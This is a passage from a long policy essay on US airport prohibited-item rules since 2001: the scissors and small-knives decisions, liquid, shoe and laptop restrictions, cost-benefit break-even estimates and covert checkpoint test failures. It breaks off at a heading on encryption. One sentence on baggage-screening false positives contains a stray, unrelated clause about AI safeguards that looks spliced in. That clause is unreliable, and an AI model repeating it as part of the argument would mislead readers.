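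Several aviation groups, including flight attendants' unions, campaigned against the plan. In its planning documents, the TSA had called for full coordination with outside groups likely to have reservations. But it had spent months developing the plan before the president of the Association of Flight Attendants learned of it on November 30, 2012, in a phone call mainly about something else. The union objected, and the administrator approved the plan shortly afterwards. The agency did not consult the Aviation Security Advisory Committee, its main panel of outside advisers, until April 22, 2013, three days before the change was to take effect. It postponed the change right after that meeting and abandoned it on June 5.

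A letter from 133 members of Congress also urged the TSA not to go ahead with the plan. GAO dates the letter March 21, 2014, but the year must be a mistake for 2013, because the TSA had already dropped the plan by March 2014.

As in 2007, GAO was not persuaded by the claimed benefits. The TSA cited a study showing that officers' success depended on what they were looking for, but the study did not require anyone to tell a 2.3-inch blade from a 2.5-inch one. At the six airports GAO visited, 25 of 35 officers and 8 of 10 security managers disagreed that allowing small knives would help officers find bombs. Five of those officers said that a knife's exact size is hard to judge on an X-ray, and they expected to open many bags to measure blades. The TSA had told officers to use their judgment based on the image.

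The agency could point to staff who disagreed. An employee advisory council had recommended the change, some officers had backed it on an internal website, and Pistole reported support at meetings with officers. Neither these groups nor GAO's 35 were representative samples. Still, the officers' objection is convincing because it describes a specific difficulty, and the TSA had not tested whether officers could overcome it.

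### Why the scissors rule survived

GAO put much of the blame for the failure of the small-knives plan on poor consultation, and TSA officials agreed in hindsight that talking to flight attendants and the advisory committee earlier would have helped. It might have, but the rule allowing scissors survived attacks from flight attendants, relatives of the dead and members of Congress. Some groups had also become less opposed to such changes by 2013. According to the TSA, Families of September 11 supported allowing small knives, although its co-founder had opposed allowing scissors.

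GAO found the same gap in the TSA's analysis both times, so better evidence does not explain why the scissors change survived and the knives plan failed. The knives plan would also have brought the United States closer to ICAO's international guidance, whereas the 2005 scissors change took it further away.

The timetable may help explain the different outcomes. In 2005 the TSA gave 20 days' notice just before Christmas, and the Senate committee set its next hearing for February 9, seven weeks after the rule took effect. In 2013 opponents of the knives plan had 51 days to organise. By the time GAO reported on the scissors rule, passengers had carried scissors for more than a year without a reported attack, and reversing the rule would have meant banning them again. The knives plan had no such record because it never took effect.

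The 2013 rule was also harder to apply. Officers could allow nearly every pair of scissors they saw, but they had to check a pocket knife's length, width, lock and grip.

The difference between the weapons probably mattered most. Scissors had been banned only because they resembled the hijackers' short knives, so Hawley could present taking them off the list as scaling back an overreaction. In 2013 the TSA had to defend allowing small knives, which were close to what the hijackers had used and which its own staff had rated a high risk to people in the cabin. The flight attendants also had a stronger argument this time, because Cavins's attacker had carried a two-and-a-half-inch blade, barely longer than the proposed limit.

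If that is right, a broad rule tends to narrow until it covers little more than the kind of item used in the incident. Sporting goods are an exception. They played no part in the attacks but were still on the prohibited list in December 2014, because the TSA had included them in its proposal to allow small knives and then dropped the whole proposal.

### The knife ban in 2026

The TSA Modernization Act of October 2018 forbids the agency to allow any knife in the cabin except plastic knives and round-bladed butter knives. This resembles the freeze that Friend wanted in 2005, but it covers only knives. For other items, the act requires the TSA to study the effects on risk and screening, check international standards and consult outside groups before changing the list. The TSA could still ban small scissors again or allow larger ones, but it would need a new law to revive its 2013 plan.

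The TSA has since made the wording stricter. In October 2023 it specified that permitted butter knives must have a round blade and a blunt edge, with no serrations, and be no longer than an ordinary table knife. Officers had kept asking how to classify knives with some of these features. The same notice bars the empty housing of a box cutter, because someone could hide a blade in it. The TSA called these changes clarifications. It also wrote that using "simple weapons" to overpower a flight crew was a known terrorist tactic, which is closer to Friend's position than to its own in 2013.

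Small knives were still banned from carry-on bags in late 2026, as far as the public evidence shows. TSA's *What Can I Bring?* says "No" to pocket knives in carry-on bags, and a TSA entry on multi-tools rules out any with a knife of any length. The Miami Herald's *TSA Alerts Travelers* (2026) reproduced an April 30, 2026 post in which the agency reminded travellers that even blades hidden in a hairbrush or comb belong in a checked bag. The concession on tools has lasted too. TSA's *Sharp Objects* page allows lock picks up to seven inches long in the cabin.

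## Three later airport restrictions: liquids, shoes and laptops

Scissors and knives were on the prohibited items list because of what the hijackers had used. Later plots involved explosives hidden in ordinary belongings, and the government responded by restricting liquids, shoes and large electronics. None of these later restrictions followed a successful attack on an American plane.

| Restriction | Trigger | In force | Length | What ended it |
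|---|---|---|---|---|
| All liquids in US cabins | Foiled plot, August 2006 | August 10 to September 26, 2006 | 47 days | Tests showing that small amounts were safe enough |
| Liquids above 3, later 3.4, ounces | The same plot | Since September 26, 2006 | Over 20 years | Still in force |
| Shoes off at US checkpoints | Failed bombing, December 2001 | August 2006 to July 8, 2025 | Almost 19 years | Better detection, according to officials |
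| Large electronics in cabins on some routes to the US | Intelligence about hidden bombs | March to July 2017 | 4 months | Airlines and airports met new conditions |
| All liquids in cabins between the US and Russia | Threat around the Sochi Olympics | February 6 to March 6, 2014 | 4 weeks | Expiry date |

### From a total liquids ban to small bottles

On August 10, 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2006), which includes the TSA, announced that British authorities had arrested extremists engaged in a "substantial plot" to destroy several US-bound airliners. The suspects had planned to use liquid explosives. DHS's *Fact Sheet* (2006), issued the same day, banned "liquids or gels of any kind" from carry-on bags, including toothpaste, hair gel and sun cream. Passengers who bought a drink beyond the checkpoint had to finish it before boarding. The only exceptions were baby formula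 and medicines, which passengers had to show to an officer.

The liquids rule was broader than the ban on cutting instruments. A reader of the TSA's blog later complained that the agency had "banned an entire state of matter". The rule was simple, but officers still enforced it inconsistently. A saleswoman told the Los Angeles Times that an officer had taken her nail polish but left the perfume and lip gloss that she had packed by accident.

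The TSA loosened the ban after three days, allowing solid lipstick and small amounts of some non-prescription medicines. On September 26 it let passengers carry liquids in three-ounce containers if all the containers fit in one clear quart-size bag. Passengers could also bring drinks bought past the checkpoint on board again. Kip Hawley said that experiments by the FBI and other laboratories had shown a total ban was no longer necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Rules for Liquids, Gels in Carry-On Bags*.

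Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of DHS, thought the TSA had given in to the public and the industry. He argued that if harmless liquids could be made into a bomb, it was dangerous to allow any amount aboard. That argument leaves out quantity. Fortune reported that laboratory tests had found that the amounts that fit into a quart-size bag could not blow up an airliner. Several attackers could still pool their bags, so the limit made an attack harder without ruling it out. Ervin's suspicion about pressure has some support. Checked baggage had risen by 20 percent during the ban, causing long delays, and an association of corporate travel managers had been urging the department to ease the ban.

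The European Union then set a limit of 100 millilitres (about 3.4 ounces), and the TSA raised its own limit to match on November 21, 2006, according to GAO. But the TSA kept its three-ounce signs because it had already sent them to 457 airports and thought the campaign was too successful to change. Two years later, readers of the TSA's blog were still complaining that some officers rejected 100-millilitre bottles.

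### Why the limit stayed

In October 2008, Hawley explained in TSA's *The Path Forward on Liquids* that an officer using a standard X-ray could see that a bag contained a bottle but could not reliably tell whether the bottle held water or an explosive. Officers could therefore use the machines to enforce a size limit, but TSA could not drop the limit and rely on the machines instead.

The TSA did have several hundred bottle scanners that could make the distinction, and it used them for spot checks and for medical liquids over the limit. But it had about 2,000 checkpoint lanes, and testing every bottle separately would presumably have slowed them badly. The agency needed a machine that could check liquids inside bags.

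This made liquids a different problem from scissors and lighters, which the TSA allowed again because it had decided they no longer posed much of a threat. Hawley said the threat from liquids would not diminish, so any easing of the rules would depend on better technology and procedures. He expected that soon. Airports were already installing a newer type of X-ray machine, and a software upgrade was supposed to let it recognise dangerous liquids. Hawley planned to drop the size limit in the autumn of 2009, with liquids in a separate bin, and to end all restrictions by the end of 2010, but neither happened.

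The European Union missed its dates too. From the beginning, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1546/2006* (2006) called for a review of the rule every six months. The text that set out the restrictions was secret, and in September 2007 the European Parliament voted 464 to 158 for a resolution asking the Commission, the EU's executive, to publish them. The European Parliament's *Resolution on measures for the implementation of the common basic standards* (2007) also noted that X-ray equipment could not detect liquid explosives. It called on the Commission to repeal the rule unless it could produce further conclusive facts, but the limit stayed in place.

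In 2010 the Commission set two dates for replacing the restrictions with screening. Airports were to screen duty-free liquids from outside the EU from April 29, 2011, and all liquids from April 29, 2013. Shortly before the first date it became clear that few airports would have the equipment, and the Commission deleted that deadline in July 2011, after it had passed. It dropped the second date in March 2013. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 245/2013* (2013) cited a "considerable operational risk" if every airport had to screen all liquids at once.

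Airports had helped bring about the second postponement. The Airport Operators Association, a British trade body, said in *AOA welcomes decision by the European Commission to postpone the relaxation* that it had lobbied against lifting the ban in 2013 and wanted to wait until the technology had matured. All that remained of the plan was a requirement that, by the end of January 2014, airports screen liquid medicines and duty-free purchases in sealed bags. The European Commission's web page *Liquids, aerosols and gels* says that the EU had envisaged the ban as temporary, until suitable screening technology became "readily available"; nobody could say when that would be.

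### New scanners and a false start

Computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of a bag, eventually made it possible to allow larger bottles. Hawley had said in 2008 that they could detect anything, solid or liquid, but were too large and expensive for the TSA to have many.

London City Airport installed CT scanners in 2023 and raised its liquid limit from 100 millilitres to two litres. The British government reinstated the 100-millilitre limit in June 2024, and the EU did the same from September 1, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *EU airports to reimpose 100ml liquid limit starting 1 September*. The European Commission wrote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) that technical information showed the scanners it had approved needed to perform better, but it did not say what they had missed. Airports could keep using the machines,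 but only for containers up to 100 millilitres.

Under the same regulation, the limit could end once manufacturers had revised their scanners and European laboratories had confirmed that the new versions met the standard. Britain recertified scanners made by Smiths Detection in April 2025, and the EU followed in July, almost 11 months after restoring the limit. Airports that had bought other makes had to wait. ACI EUROPE, the trade body for European airports, complained in *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) that there was "absolutely no visibility" about when these other machines would be tested.

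ACI EUROPE's impatience is understandable, because it represents airports that had paid for scanners and could not use them fully. The industry's interests had shifted considerably since 2012, when British airports lobbied to keep the limit because they lacked suitable equipment. By 2025 many European airports had that equipment, so the industry wanted the limit lifted.

Since then, liquid limits have eased airport by airport. *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules* (Connor, 2025) reported that Germany's two-litre allowance would apply only at checkpoints with the advanced scanners. Gatwick raised its limit to two litres in late 2025, and Heathrow did so at every terminal in January 2026, according to *This International Airport Just Ended Liquid Limits for Carry-On Bags* (Puckett, 2026). *Heathrow Airport now lets you take your big shampoo* (ShortList) put the cost of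 Heathrow's upgrade at about a billion pounds.

In late 2025, most UK airports still had a 100-millilitre limit on liquids, according to the British government guidance *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports*. By mid-2026 most had dropped it, though Luton and Manchester had not, according to Baker's *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026*. Claffey (2026) reported in *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage* that the Irish airport ended its limit in September 2026. Munich was about to end its limit at all checkpoints, according to ntv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026).

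The scanners have brought some new restrictions. Passengers in Britain must empty vacuum flasks because the machines cannot scan through the insulation. Baker also found that officers at some airports were searching more bags by hand because the scanners flagged certain foods and bottles. With such false positives (harmless items flagged as dangerous), officers can end up stopping passengers more often even when a more capable detector lets them carry more.

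### American water bottles and trusted access

The United States has moved more slowly. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said the size limit on liquids "may be the next big announcement", according to CBS News. Two people familiar with the government's thinking expected it to raise the limit rather than abolish it. The TSA had CT scanners at 285 of the country's 432 commercial airports but did not expect to finish installing them until 2043, The Spokesman-Review reported.

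The announcement was narrower than Noem had suggested. In September 2026 officials said they were considering letting TSA PreCheck members carry full water bottles through some checkpoints. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported that the 3.4-ounce limit on other liquids remained in effect. The change would come "in the coming months" at airports with equipment that could distinguish water from other liquids. Officials had not named the airports. As far as public reports show, no airport had begun allowing the bottles by early December.

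PreCheck, which opened in 2011, offers lighter screening to travellers who pay a fee and pass a background check. It is a form of trusted access, meaning fewer restrictions for people who have passed checks on their identity and purpose. However, the TSA mainly checks identity and criminal or security records, and it cannot know why a member is flying on a given day.

PreCheck's benefits have been growing. Washington Examiner's *Mullin loosens restrictions on non-flyers accessing airport gates* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, announced a programme that lets PreCheck members without a ticket go to the gates at 13 airports. This loosens another restriction imposed after September 11. New PreCheck lanes will also compare travellers' faces with their identity records and use 3D scanners for bags and bodies. ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers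 to bring water bottles through security* (2026) described the plan to allow water bottles as part of those lanes.

A background check on a passenger gives officers little information about what is in a bottle, and a scanner that can recognise water can do so regardless of who is carrying it. The main reason for limiting the bottles to PreCheck members is probably money. FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026) reported that the TSA lacks the funds to put the equipment in every PreCheck lane, let alone every lane. Officials may also want lower-risk passengers to go first while the equipment is new, which would be sensible after what happened in Europe in 2024.

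Trusted access also leaves its members dependent on the agency that grants it. In February 2026 DHS announced that it was suspending PreCheck, but the TSA then said the programme was still operating (WBUR, *TSA says PreCheck still operational after previous announcement of suspension*, 2026). A suspension could have cost members a benefit they had paid for overnight, while other passengers would have noticed longer queues at most.

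### Shoes

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives hidden in his shoes, but passengers and crew overpowered him. American officers began asking some travellers to take their shoes off for X-ray, but the TSA did not make this a general requirement until August 2006.

The timing suggests that Reid's attempt was not the only cause. The general rule arrived in the same month as the liquids ban, after a plot that did not involve shoes. That plot seems to have prompted the TSA to tighten its defences against explosives in general, including shoe bombs, which Reid had already tried. A rule that people trace to one incident may therefore have taken its final form because of a later one.

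The shoe rule was also very broad. One man had hidden a bomb in his shoes, and for nearly 19 years the TSA made ordinary passengers take off even sandals and slippers. Young children, older passengers and PreCheck members could usually keep their shoes on, and by the time the rule ended, many travellers had been doing so for more than a decade.

Noem ended the shoe-removal requirement for everyone on July 8, 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a pilot programme had shown that the TSA had the equipment to keep planes safe without it. The Points Guy, a travel site, reported that the department's leaders credited improvements in technology since 2006. The technology did improve, as the TSA had only about 40 body scanners nationwide in October 2008, and by 2014 GAO listed them among the TSA's standard methods.

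Better detection can only partly explain why the shoe rule ended when it did, because the equipment improved gradually and the rule ended in a day. The exemptions suggest that the TSA had long considered shoes a manageable risk for some passengers, but someone still had to decide that the risk was acceptable for all of them and take the blame if that decision was wrong. At the time, Noem was publicly questioning "everything TSA does", which probably mattered as much as the pilot.

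### Laptops

In March 2017 DHS barred electronic devices larger than a mobile phone from the cabin on direct flights to the United States from ten airports in eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The airports included Dubai, Doha, Abu Dhabi and Istanbul. Passengers had to put laptops, tablets and cameras in their checked bags. Officials cited intelligence that terrorist groups were trying to hide bombs in consumer goods. A year earlier, a bomb that investigators believed was inside a laptop had blown a hole in an airliner over Somalia, killing only the suspected bomber.

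The ban covered a broad range of objects but applied in only a few places. Britain announced a similar ban on the same day, but its list of countries differed, leaving out Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Both governments said they were acting on intelligence, so the difference made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the lists matched the threat.

In May 2017 the restriction looked likely to spread, as American officials discussed extending it to flights from Europe, which would have affected far more passengers. On June 28 DHS instead set new security conditions for all of the roughly 280 foreign airports with direct flights to the United States, including more testing of devices for traces of explosives and closer vetting of passengers. Airlines that complied could continue to allow electronics in the cabin, or allow them again if they were already under the ban. Those that did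 not comply could face restrictions.

Abu Dhabi was the first of the ten airports to have the ban lifted, within days. Dubai, Istanbul and Doha followed in the first week of July. Riyadh was the last, later that month, about four months after the ban began.

The laptop ban ended quickly because airlines and airports could meet DHS's condition by testing more laptops with existing equipment. In 2006, by contrast, nobody could buy a machine that would check every liquid in a carry-on bag. Each airport could also leave the ban without waiting for the others. The Gulf airlines had a strong reason to act quickly because they depended on business travellers who wanted to work during long flights. Passengers got their laptops back, but officers inspected them more closely, including at airports that the ban had never covered.

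### The four-week ban on flights to Russia

The Sochi restriction followed a warning that terrorists might hide explosives in toothpaste tubes on flights to the 2014 Winter Olympics. From February 6, the TSA told airlines flying between the United States and Russia not to let passengers bring any liquids, gels or aerosols into the cabin, except medicines. This was essentially the total ban of August 2006, but it covered only flights between two countries and had an end date of March 6.

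According to GAO, the TSA does not run checkpoints abroad, so it issued a security directive to American airlines and an emergency amendment to foreign ones, ordering them to carry out the measures for a set period. It generally uses these orders for urgent, short-term needs. For longer-lasting changes, it coordinates with ICAO and the governments concerned. The end date was therefore a routine part of handling a short-term threat and did not depend on the invention of a better scanner.

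An expiry date was also easy to set in this case because the threat was tied to an event due to end on February 23. The ban ended 11 days after that date. The 2006 plot, by contrast, had revealed a method that attackers could use on any flight in any year. If the TSA had put an expiry date on the liquids limit, it might well have removed the date when the technology was not ready, as the European Commission did in 2011 and 2013. After the Sochi ban ended, passengers could again carry liquids to Russia, but only in containers of up to 3.4 ounces, so they did not return to the rules of early 2006 either.

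## What the airport restrictions cost and what they prevented

The item bans took effect at every American airport at once, so researchers could not compare airports with and without them. The best estimates of how much security after September 11 burdened travellers are for a different measure, the screening of checked bags, which airports began at different times.

### Lost flights and extra road deaths

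Before the attacks, only about 5 percent of checked bags were screened. Congress required the TSA to screen all of them by the end of 2002. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) compared passenger numbers at airports that had started screening every checked bag with numbers at airports that had not. New York's JFK, for example, started in late October 2002, and Atlanta started around the New Year. The data covered every tenth domestic ticket sold between 1999 and 2003.

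To check whether something else had changed at the same airports at the same time, the three economists also counted passengers changing planes there, who took the same flights without going through security again. The number of these passengers did not clearly change. Among passengers starting a journey, baggage screening cut numbers by about 6 percent overall, with a margin of error from about 1 to 11 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. On trips under 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving was a realistic alternative, the drop was about 16 percent.

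The likely reason is the extra time screening took. At most airports, passengers had to take their bags from the ticket counter to a screening area. The larger machines wrongly flagged almost 30 percent of bags, and AI safeguards also produce false positives.

Blalock and colleagues estimated that the airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002. They also estimated that about 129 people died on the roads in that quarter because travellers drove instead of flying. They calculated the deaths by multiplying 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip, and then by 15 road deaths per million lost boardings, a ratio from their earlier research. They called both results very rough. Both are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every airport screened bags throughout the quarter. According to the study's own data, 33 of the 50 busiest airports started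 on January 1, 2003, after the quarter had ended.

*Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an earlier essay for the much-repeated figure of "500 or more" extra road deaths a year. That figure looks like the 129 deaths multiplied by four, a step the 2007 study does not support. The study could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003, and it predicted that passengers would return as airports made screening less of a nuisance.

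Some estimates for the months just after the attacks are larger, but they cover more than the effect of security rules. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks, including both fear and annoyance at the queues. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, attributed the extra deaths to fear of flying and calculated that in three months they outnumbered the passengers killed on the four planes.

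None of these numbers measures the cost of banning scissors or nail files. The 2007 study mentions the ban on nail clippers as one of the new inconveniences, but its method filters out anything that changed nationwide at once. The study also examined the federal takeover of passenger checkpoints, which happened airport by airport in 2002, and found no clear effect on passenger numbers. That takeover changed who did the screening but not the list of banned items. The bans may have added to the baggage effect, since a passenger who wanted to travel with a pocket knife had to check a bag.

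### The break-even test

A fair accounting would weigh these costs against the attacks that security prevented, but nobody knows how many there were. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) instead calculates how frequent attacks would have to be for a measure to justify its cost.

Suppose a measure costs C dollars a year. Let r be the share of attempted attacks that it stops and that all the other defences would have missed, and let L be the loss from a successful attack. If terrorists make p attempts a year, the measure saves p × r × L dollars a year on average. It is worth having only if that saving is larger than C, or in other words if

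p > C / (rL)

A secondary barrier is a light gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while the pilots have the door open in flight. Stewart and Mueller estimated that fitting one to every American airliner would cost $13.5 million a year. They assumed that the barriers would stop 5 percent of attempts and that a hijacked plane flown into a building would cost $50 billion. On those assumptions, the barriers would save an average of $2.5 billion per attempt. They would pay for themselves if the chance of an attempt without them were at least about half a percent a year, or one attempt every 185 years or so.

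Air marshals, the armed officers who fly undercover, cost about $1.2 billion a year, including the seats airlines give up for them. Stewart and Mueller credited them with stopping only 1 percent of attempts because they are on so few flights. At that rate, there would have to be 2.4 attempts every year for the marshals to justify their cost.

| Measure and share of attempts stopped (r) | Loss of $10 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
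|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers, 3% | 4.5% a year | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Secondary barriers, 5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Secondary barriers, 15% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Air marshals, 1% | 12 attempts a year | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Air marshals, 2% | 6 attempts a year | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Halving either r or L doubles the threshold. The lowest loss in the table is close to the cost of the attack on the Pentagon, and the highest is close to the cost of all the September 11 attacks. Barriers look worthwhile almost everywhere in the table. Air marshals, even in their best case, look worthwhile only if there is an attempt at least every three years or so. The 1 percent used for them was already generous, because Stewart and Mueller rounded it up from their best estimate of 0.6 percent. Without the rounding, the threshold is four attempts a year.

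The paper's thresholds are easy to misread because it describes them as rates of "otherwise successful" attacks, but the arithmetic counts all serious attempts, most of which other defences would stop. Air marshals would stop about one in ten of the hijackers who would have got past every other defence, and they would break even at one such attack every four years. That threshold is much lower, but nobody has repeated the September 11 attacks in 25 years.

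Stewart and Mueller acknowledged that these results depend on guesses about how well each defence works. They did not test a ban on any item, and the closest they came was their earlier study of full-body scanners, which they cite in the 2013 paper. By that study's estimate, one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90 percent sure that the scanners were worth the money.

### What a cockpit door does that a knife ban cannot

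The FAA required airlines to install hardened cockpit doors by 2003. The doors cost $30,000 to $50,000 each. Over ten years, they cost $300 million to $500 million in total, including fuel to carry the extra weight. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a door would keep out 75 percent of the hijackers who reached it, and thought this estimate was probably too low.

Their assumptions imply a break-even figure for the doors, though they didn't publish one. The doors would stop about 20 percent of attempts that nothing else would catch. At $40 million a year, and with a loss of $50 billion from a successful attack, the doors break even if terrorists would try once in 250 years. In a 2008 paper quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), the same two researchers credited the doors with a 16.67 percent cut in risk for $40 million, and air marshals with a 1.67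 percent cut for $900 million. Each percentage point of risk reduction therefore cost about $2.4 million with doors and $540 million with marshals.

A cockpit door protects the plane's controls, which the September 11 hijackers were after. It works the same way whether the person outside has a knife, a broken bottle or no weapon, and passengers don't have to give up any belongings. A knife ban works only if an officer finds the knife, and it prevents fewer hijackings once the doors are in place. If a door stops three quarters of the hijackers who reach it, it also stops three quarters of the hijackings that a knife ban could have prevented.

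The cockpit door doesn't stop bombs or protect the flight attendants, who are outside it. Pilots also have to open it on many flights for meals and toilet breaks, and if attackers got in then, the door would protect them.

### What undercover testers carried through

In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from undercover tests of American airport checkpoints (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Testers had tried 70 times to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through, and had succeeded 67 times. One tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The homeland security secretary promptly moved the TSA's acting head to another job, according to *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015).

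Accounts of these tests conflict. ABC News described specialist "Red Teams" at dozens of airports. John Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told a House committee in *TSA: Security Gaps* that his office had tested eight airports, using auditors "without any special knowledge or training". The difference matters because the TSA's standard excuse for such failures was the testers' expertise. In 2013 its administrator, John Pistole, called them "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Inspector general's auditors presumably know more about checkpoints than most people, but Roth's description makes that excuse hard to accept. Roth would not confirm the failure rate, which was classified, but called the results "disappointing and troubling".

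Later test results were somewhat better or remain secret. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said the checkpoints had failed more than half the time and, when 80 percent was suggested, replied, "You are in the ballpark." The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017) confirmed problems with officers, equipment and procedures in its official summary but gave no failure rate. GAO (2019) found that the TSA, which also runs its own covert tests, had set no time frames or milestones for fixing the weaknesses those tests exposed.

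When Secretary Noem ended the shoe rule in July 2025, officials credited better detection. On August 26, seven weeks later, the inspector general sent her an urgent letter about a finding from the newest round of covert tests. No failure rate from these tests is public. A press release from Senator Tammy Duckworth, carried by Capitol Releases, quoted a report that full-body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the policy had accidentally created a new vulnerability. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. By March 2026 the TSA still had not said whether it agreed with the inspector general's report. In November 2026 Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the policy had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman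 calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

A high miss rate shows that the checkpoint is a weak barrier to someone who has already decided to attempt an attack, but it is a much poorer measure of how many people the checkpoint discourages. If officers catch 5 percent of weapons, a lone attacker has a 95 percent chance of getting through. If five attackers each carry a weapon, however, there is a 23 percent chance that officers catch at least one of them. That chance rises to 67 percent if officers catch 20 percent of weapons. Those odds might well put off a group that has spent a year on a plot, especially if it overestimates how many weapons officers catch.

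Deterrence also depends on what happens to people who are caught. Someone caught with a bomb can expect to go to prison, while someone caught with a small knife usually hands it over and boards the plane. An attacker with a small knife can therefore treat a failed attempt as practice, so a low detection rate probably deters bombers more than it deters people carrying the small items on the list.

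### The case for broad bans

A ban costs each passenger very little. Blalock and colleagues valued travellers' time at about $25 an hour, so a ten-second delay costs each passenger about 7 cents. The TSA screened 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, which puts the total at roughly $46 million a year. If the ban stopped 1 percent of attempts, the share that Stewart and Mueller assumed for air marshals, it would pay for itself if there were one attempt every 11 years. With a one-minute delay, there would have to be an attempt about every two years for the ban to pay for itself.

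Nobody has measured the delay, but GAO's finding that officers spent less than 1 percent of their time on sharp objects suggests that it was a matter of seconds. Short delays may also matter less than an hourly rate implies. In a simulation, Xu, Holguin-Veras and Bhat found that cutting inspection from twenty minutes to ten benefited travellers little. On these assumptions, a ban on knives looks like better value than the air marshals, even with some allowance for the property passengers lost.

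The weak point is the 1 percent. A ban on knives might achieve it, but adding scissors, nail files and corkscrews to the list makes passengers lose more time and property, and each addition stops fewer attacks, because it is hard to imagine a hijacker who could succeed with a nail file but not with something still allowed on board.

Defenders of long lists reply that attackers adapt, and can learn from a narrow ban what to bring instead. Roth made the related argument that because intelligence agencies had not known 17 of the 19 hijackers, "each and every passenger must be screened in some way." That is a good reason to have a checkpoint, but it justifies a long list only if the banned items are much better weapons than permitted ones such as pens and belts. Stewart and Mueller also doubted that most terrorists adapt well, citing research on militants in Britain and Spain who planned poorly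 and made frequent mistakes.

Several weak security measures can together stop most hijackings. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of 11 measures applied before boarding, from intelligence work to the checkpoint itself, would stop only 10 percent of hijackers. If the measures fail independently, the chance of getting past all 11 is 0.9 to the 11th power, or 31 percent, so together they stop 69 percent. Passengers, crew, other armed officers on board and the cockpit door bring the total to 93 percent. One could use this reasoning to defend the ban on almost any item on the prohibited list.

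But by the same arithmetic, each extra layer adds less. A measure that stops one hijacker in ten raises the share stopped by 10 percentage points on its own, but by only about 0.7 points when other layers already stop 93 percent. The layers also may not fail independently, since a plotter who has studied airport security may know how to avoid several of them. Some may not even be in place, as Roth's auditors found when they reported "layers of security simply missing".

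None of this answers the flight attendants' 2005 objection, because Stewart and Mueller counted only planes that hijackers seize and crash, not stabbings in the cabin. Their paper values a life at $6.5 million, so a ban that costs $46 million a year would have to prevent about seven deaths a year to justify its cost on crew safety alone. Preventing serious injuries would also count as a benefit, as would reducing the fear of working in a cabin where passengers may carry blades. For small scissors and tools, seven deaths a year looks far too high, given that GAO found fourteen months without a reported attack. Small knives may be different, but they have been banned since 2001, so there is no comparable American record.

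### Why the absence of attacks proves little

Since 2001 nobody has seized an American airliner and flown it into a building. The knife ban may have helped, but other possible reasons include the cockpit doors, passengers' willingness to fight, better intelligence, a shortage of capable terrorists, and attackers choosing easier targets. In another paper, Stewart and Mueller found that attacks on aviation make up only 0.5 percent of all terrorist attacks.

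The record provides little evidence about whether security measures prevented attacks. Air marshals, for example, have made several dozen arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism. These arrests are consistent with both a supporter's claim that marshals scared terrorists away and a critic's claim that there were none on board.

Successful attacks are so rare that we cannot tell from history whether the country needs the secondary barriers. Twenty-five years without one is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a yearly risk anywhere between zero and about 11 percent. The barriers are worth buying at a risk of half a percent, which falls within that range.

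Quiet years are as hard to interpret after a ban ends as they are during it. Passengers have carried small scissors since December 2005 without a repeat of September 11. This doesn't prove that the scissors ban was useless, but it rules out the possibility that the ban was holding back many attackers who were ready to use scissors. The shoe rule ended much more recently, and an uneventful year and a half is almost no evidence about whether the vulnerability that the inspector general described is real.

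Less dramatic incidents would make a better test because they are more common. Researchers could compare how often people use small blades to assault or threaten others on American flights and on flights from countries that follow ICAO's looser guidance on knives.

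## Earlier limits on software: encryption and intrusion tools

The FAA banned knives from airliner cabins on September 12, 2001. The next day Senator Judd Gregg, a Republican from New Hampshire, told the Senate that companies making encryption products should give the government a way to read messages sent with them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is dual-use because terrorists can use it, but so can banks and online shoppers. Officials did not restrict encryption as they had knives.

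### Gregg's proposal

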